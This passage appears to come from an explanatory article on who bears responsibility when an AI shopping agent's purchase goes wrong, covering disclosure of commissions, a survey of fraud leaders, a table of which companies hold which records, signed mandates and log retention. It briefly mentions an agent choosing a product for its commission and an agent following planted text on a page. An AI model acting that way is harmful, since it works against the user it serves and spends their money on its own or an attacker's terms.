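Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* puts more weight on whether an agent is loyal to its user. An authorised payment can still harm the user if the agent chose a product for the commission. The banks' transparency principle would require the commission to be disclosed but wouldn't ban it.

Even specialists disagree about who should pay when an AI agent's transaction goes wrong. In a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium, 39% of fraud and risk leaders held the AI provider responsible, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank (Digital Transactions, 2026). The question covered many kinds of failure, so respondents may have disagreed partly because they had different cases in mind.

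### Which records would settle the dispute

The six banks want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). For the running shoe purchase, several companies would each hold part of that record.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could prove |
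|---|---|---|
| The user's request and any later messages | The agent's provider | Whether the user asked for road shoes or set other conditions |
| The pages and products the agent considered | The agent's provider | Whether the agent misread a listing or followed planted text |
| The listing as it appeared that day | The merchant | Whether the description was accurate |
| The mandate or the limits on the payment token | The merchant, the payment company and the agent's provider, depending on the system | What the user authorised in advance |
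| The approval and security check | The card issuer or wallet provider | Whether the user approved this particular order |
| The receipt and delivery record | The merchant | What the user received |

US law requires the card issuer to prove that a payment was authorised, but the first two records, which best explain the agent's choice, belong to a company the issuer does not control. The user may have a copy of the conversation but probably not of everything the agent read. In the EU, the user can ask the provider for their personal data under the GDPR, but the provider has a month to reply and may not have kept every page the agent read.

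Signed mandates would solve only part of this problem. A mandate for "running shoes, maximum $150" would be strong evidence for the merchant and against the user, since trail shoes arguably meet that description. To win, the user would need conditions specific enough to exclude trail shoes, such as "for road running".

Card companies are trying to standardise this evidence. In September, EMVCo (2026), which manages technical specifications for payment cards, released a draft framework that covers how to establish that a consumer delegated a purchase to an agent. The draft gives consumers no legal rights.

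An organisation that uses agents can arrange access to the evidence through its contracts. Mondaq recommends checking whether agreements with agent platforms and payment processors provide the logs needed to contest a payment, and whether the organisation can preserve them once a dispute begins. The retention period also matters, because PSD2 gives consumers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days could destroy the best evidence a year before the claim arrives.
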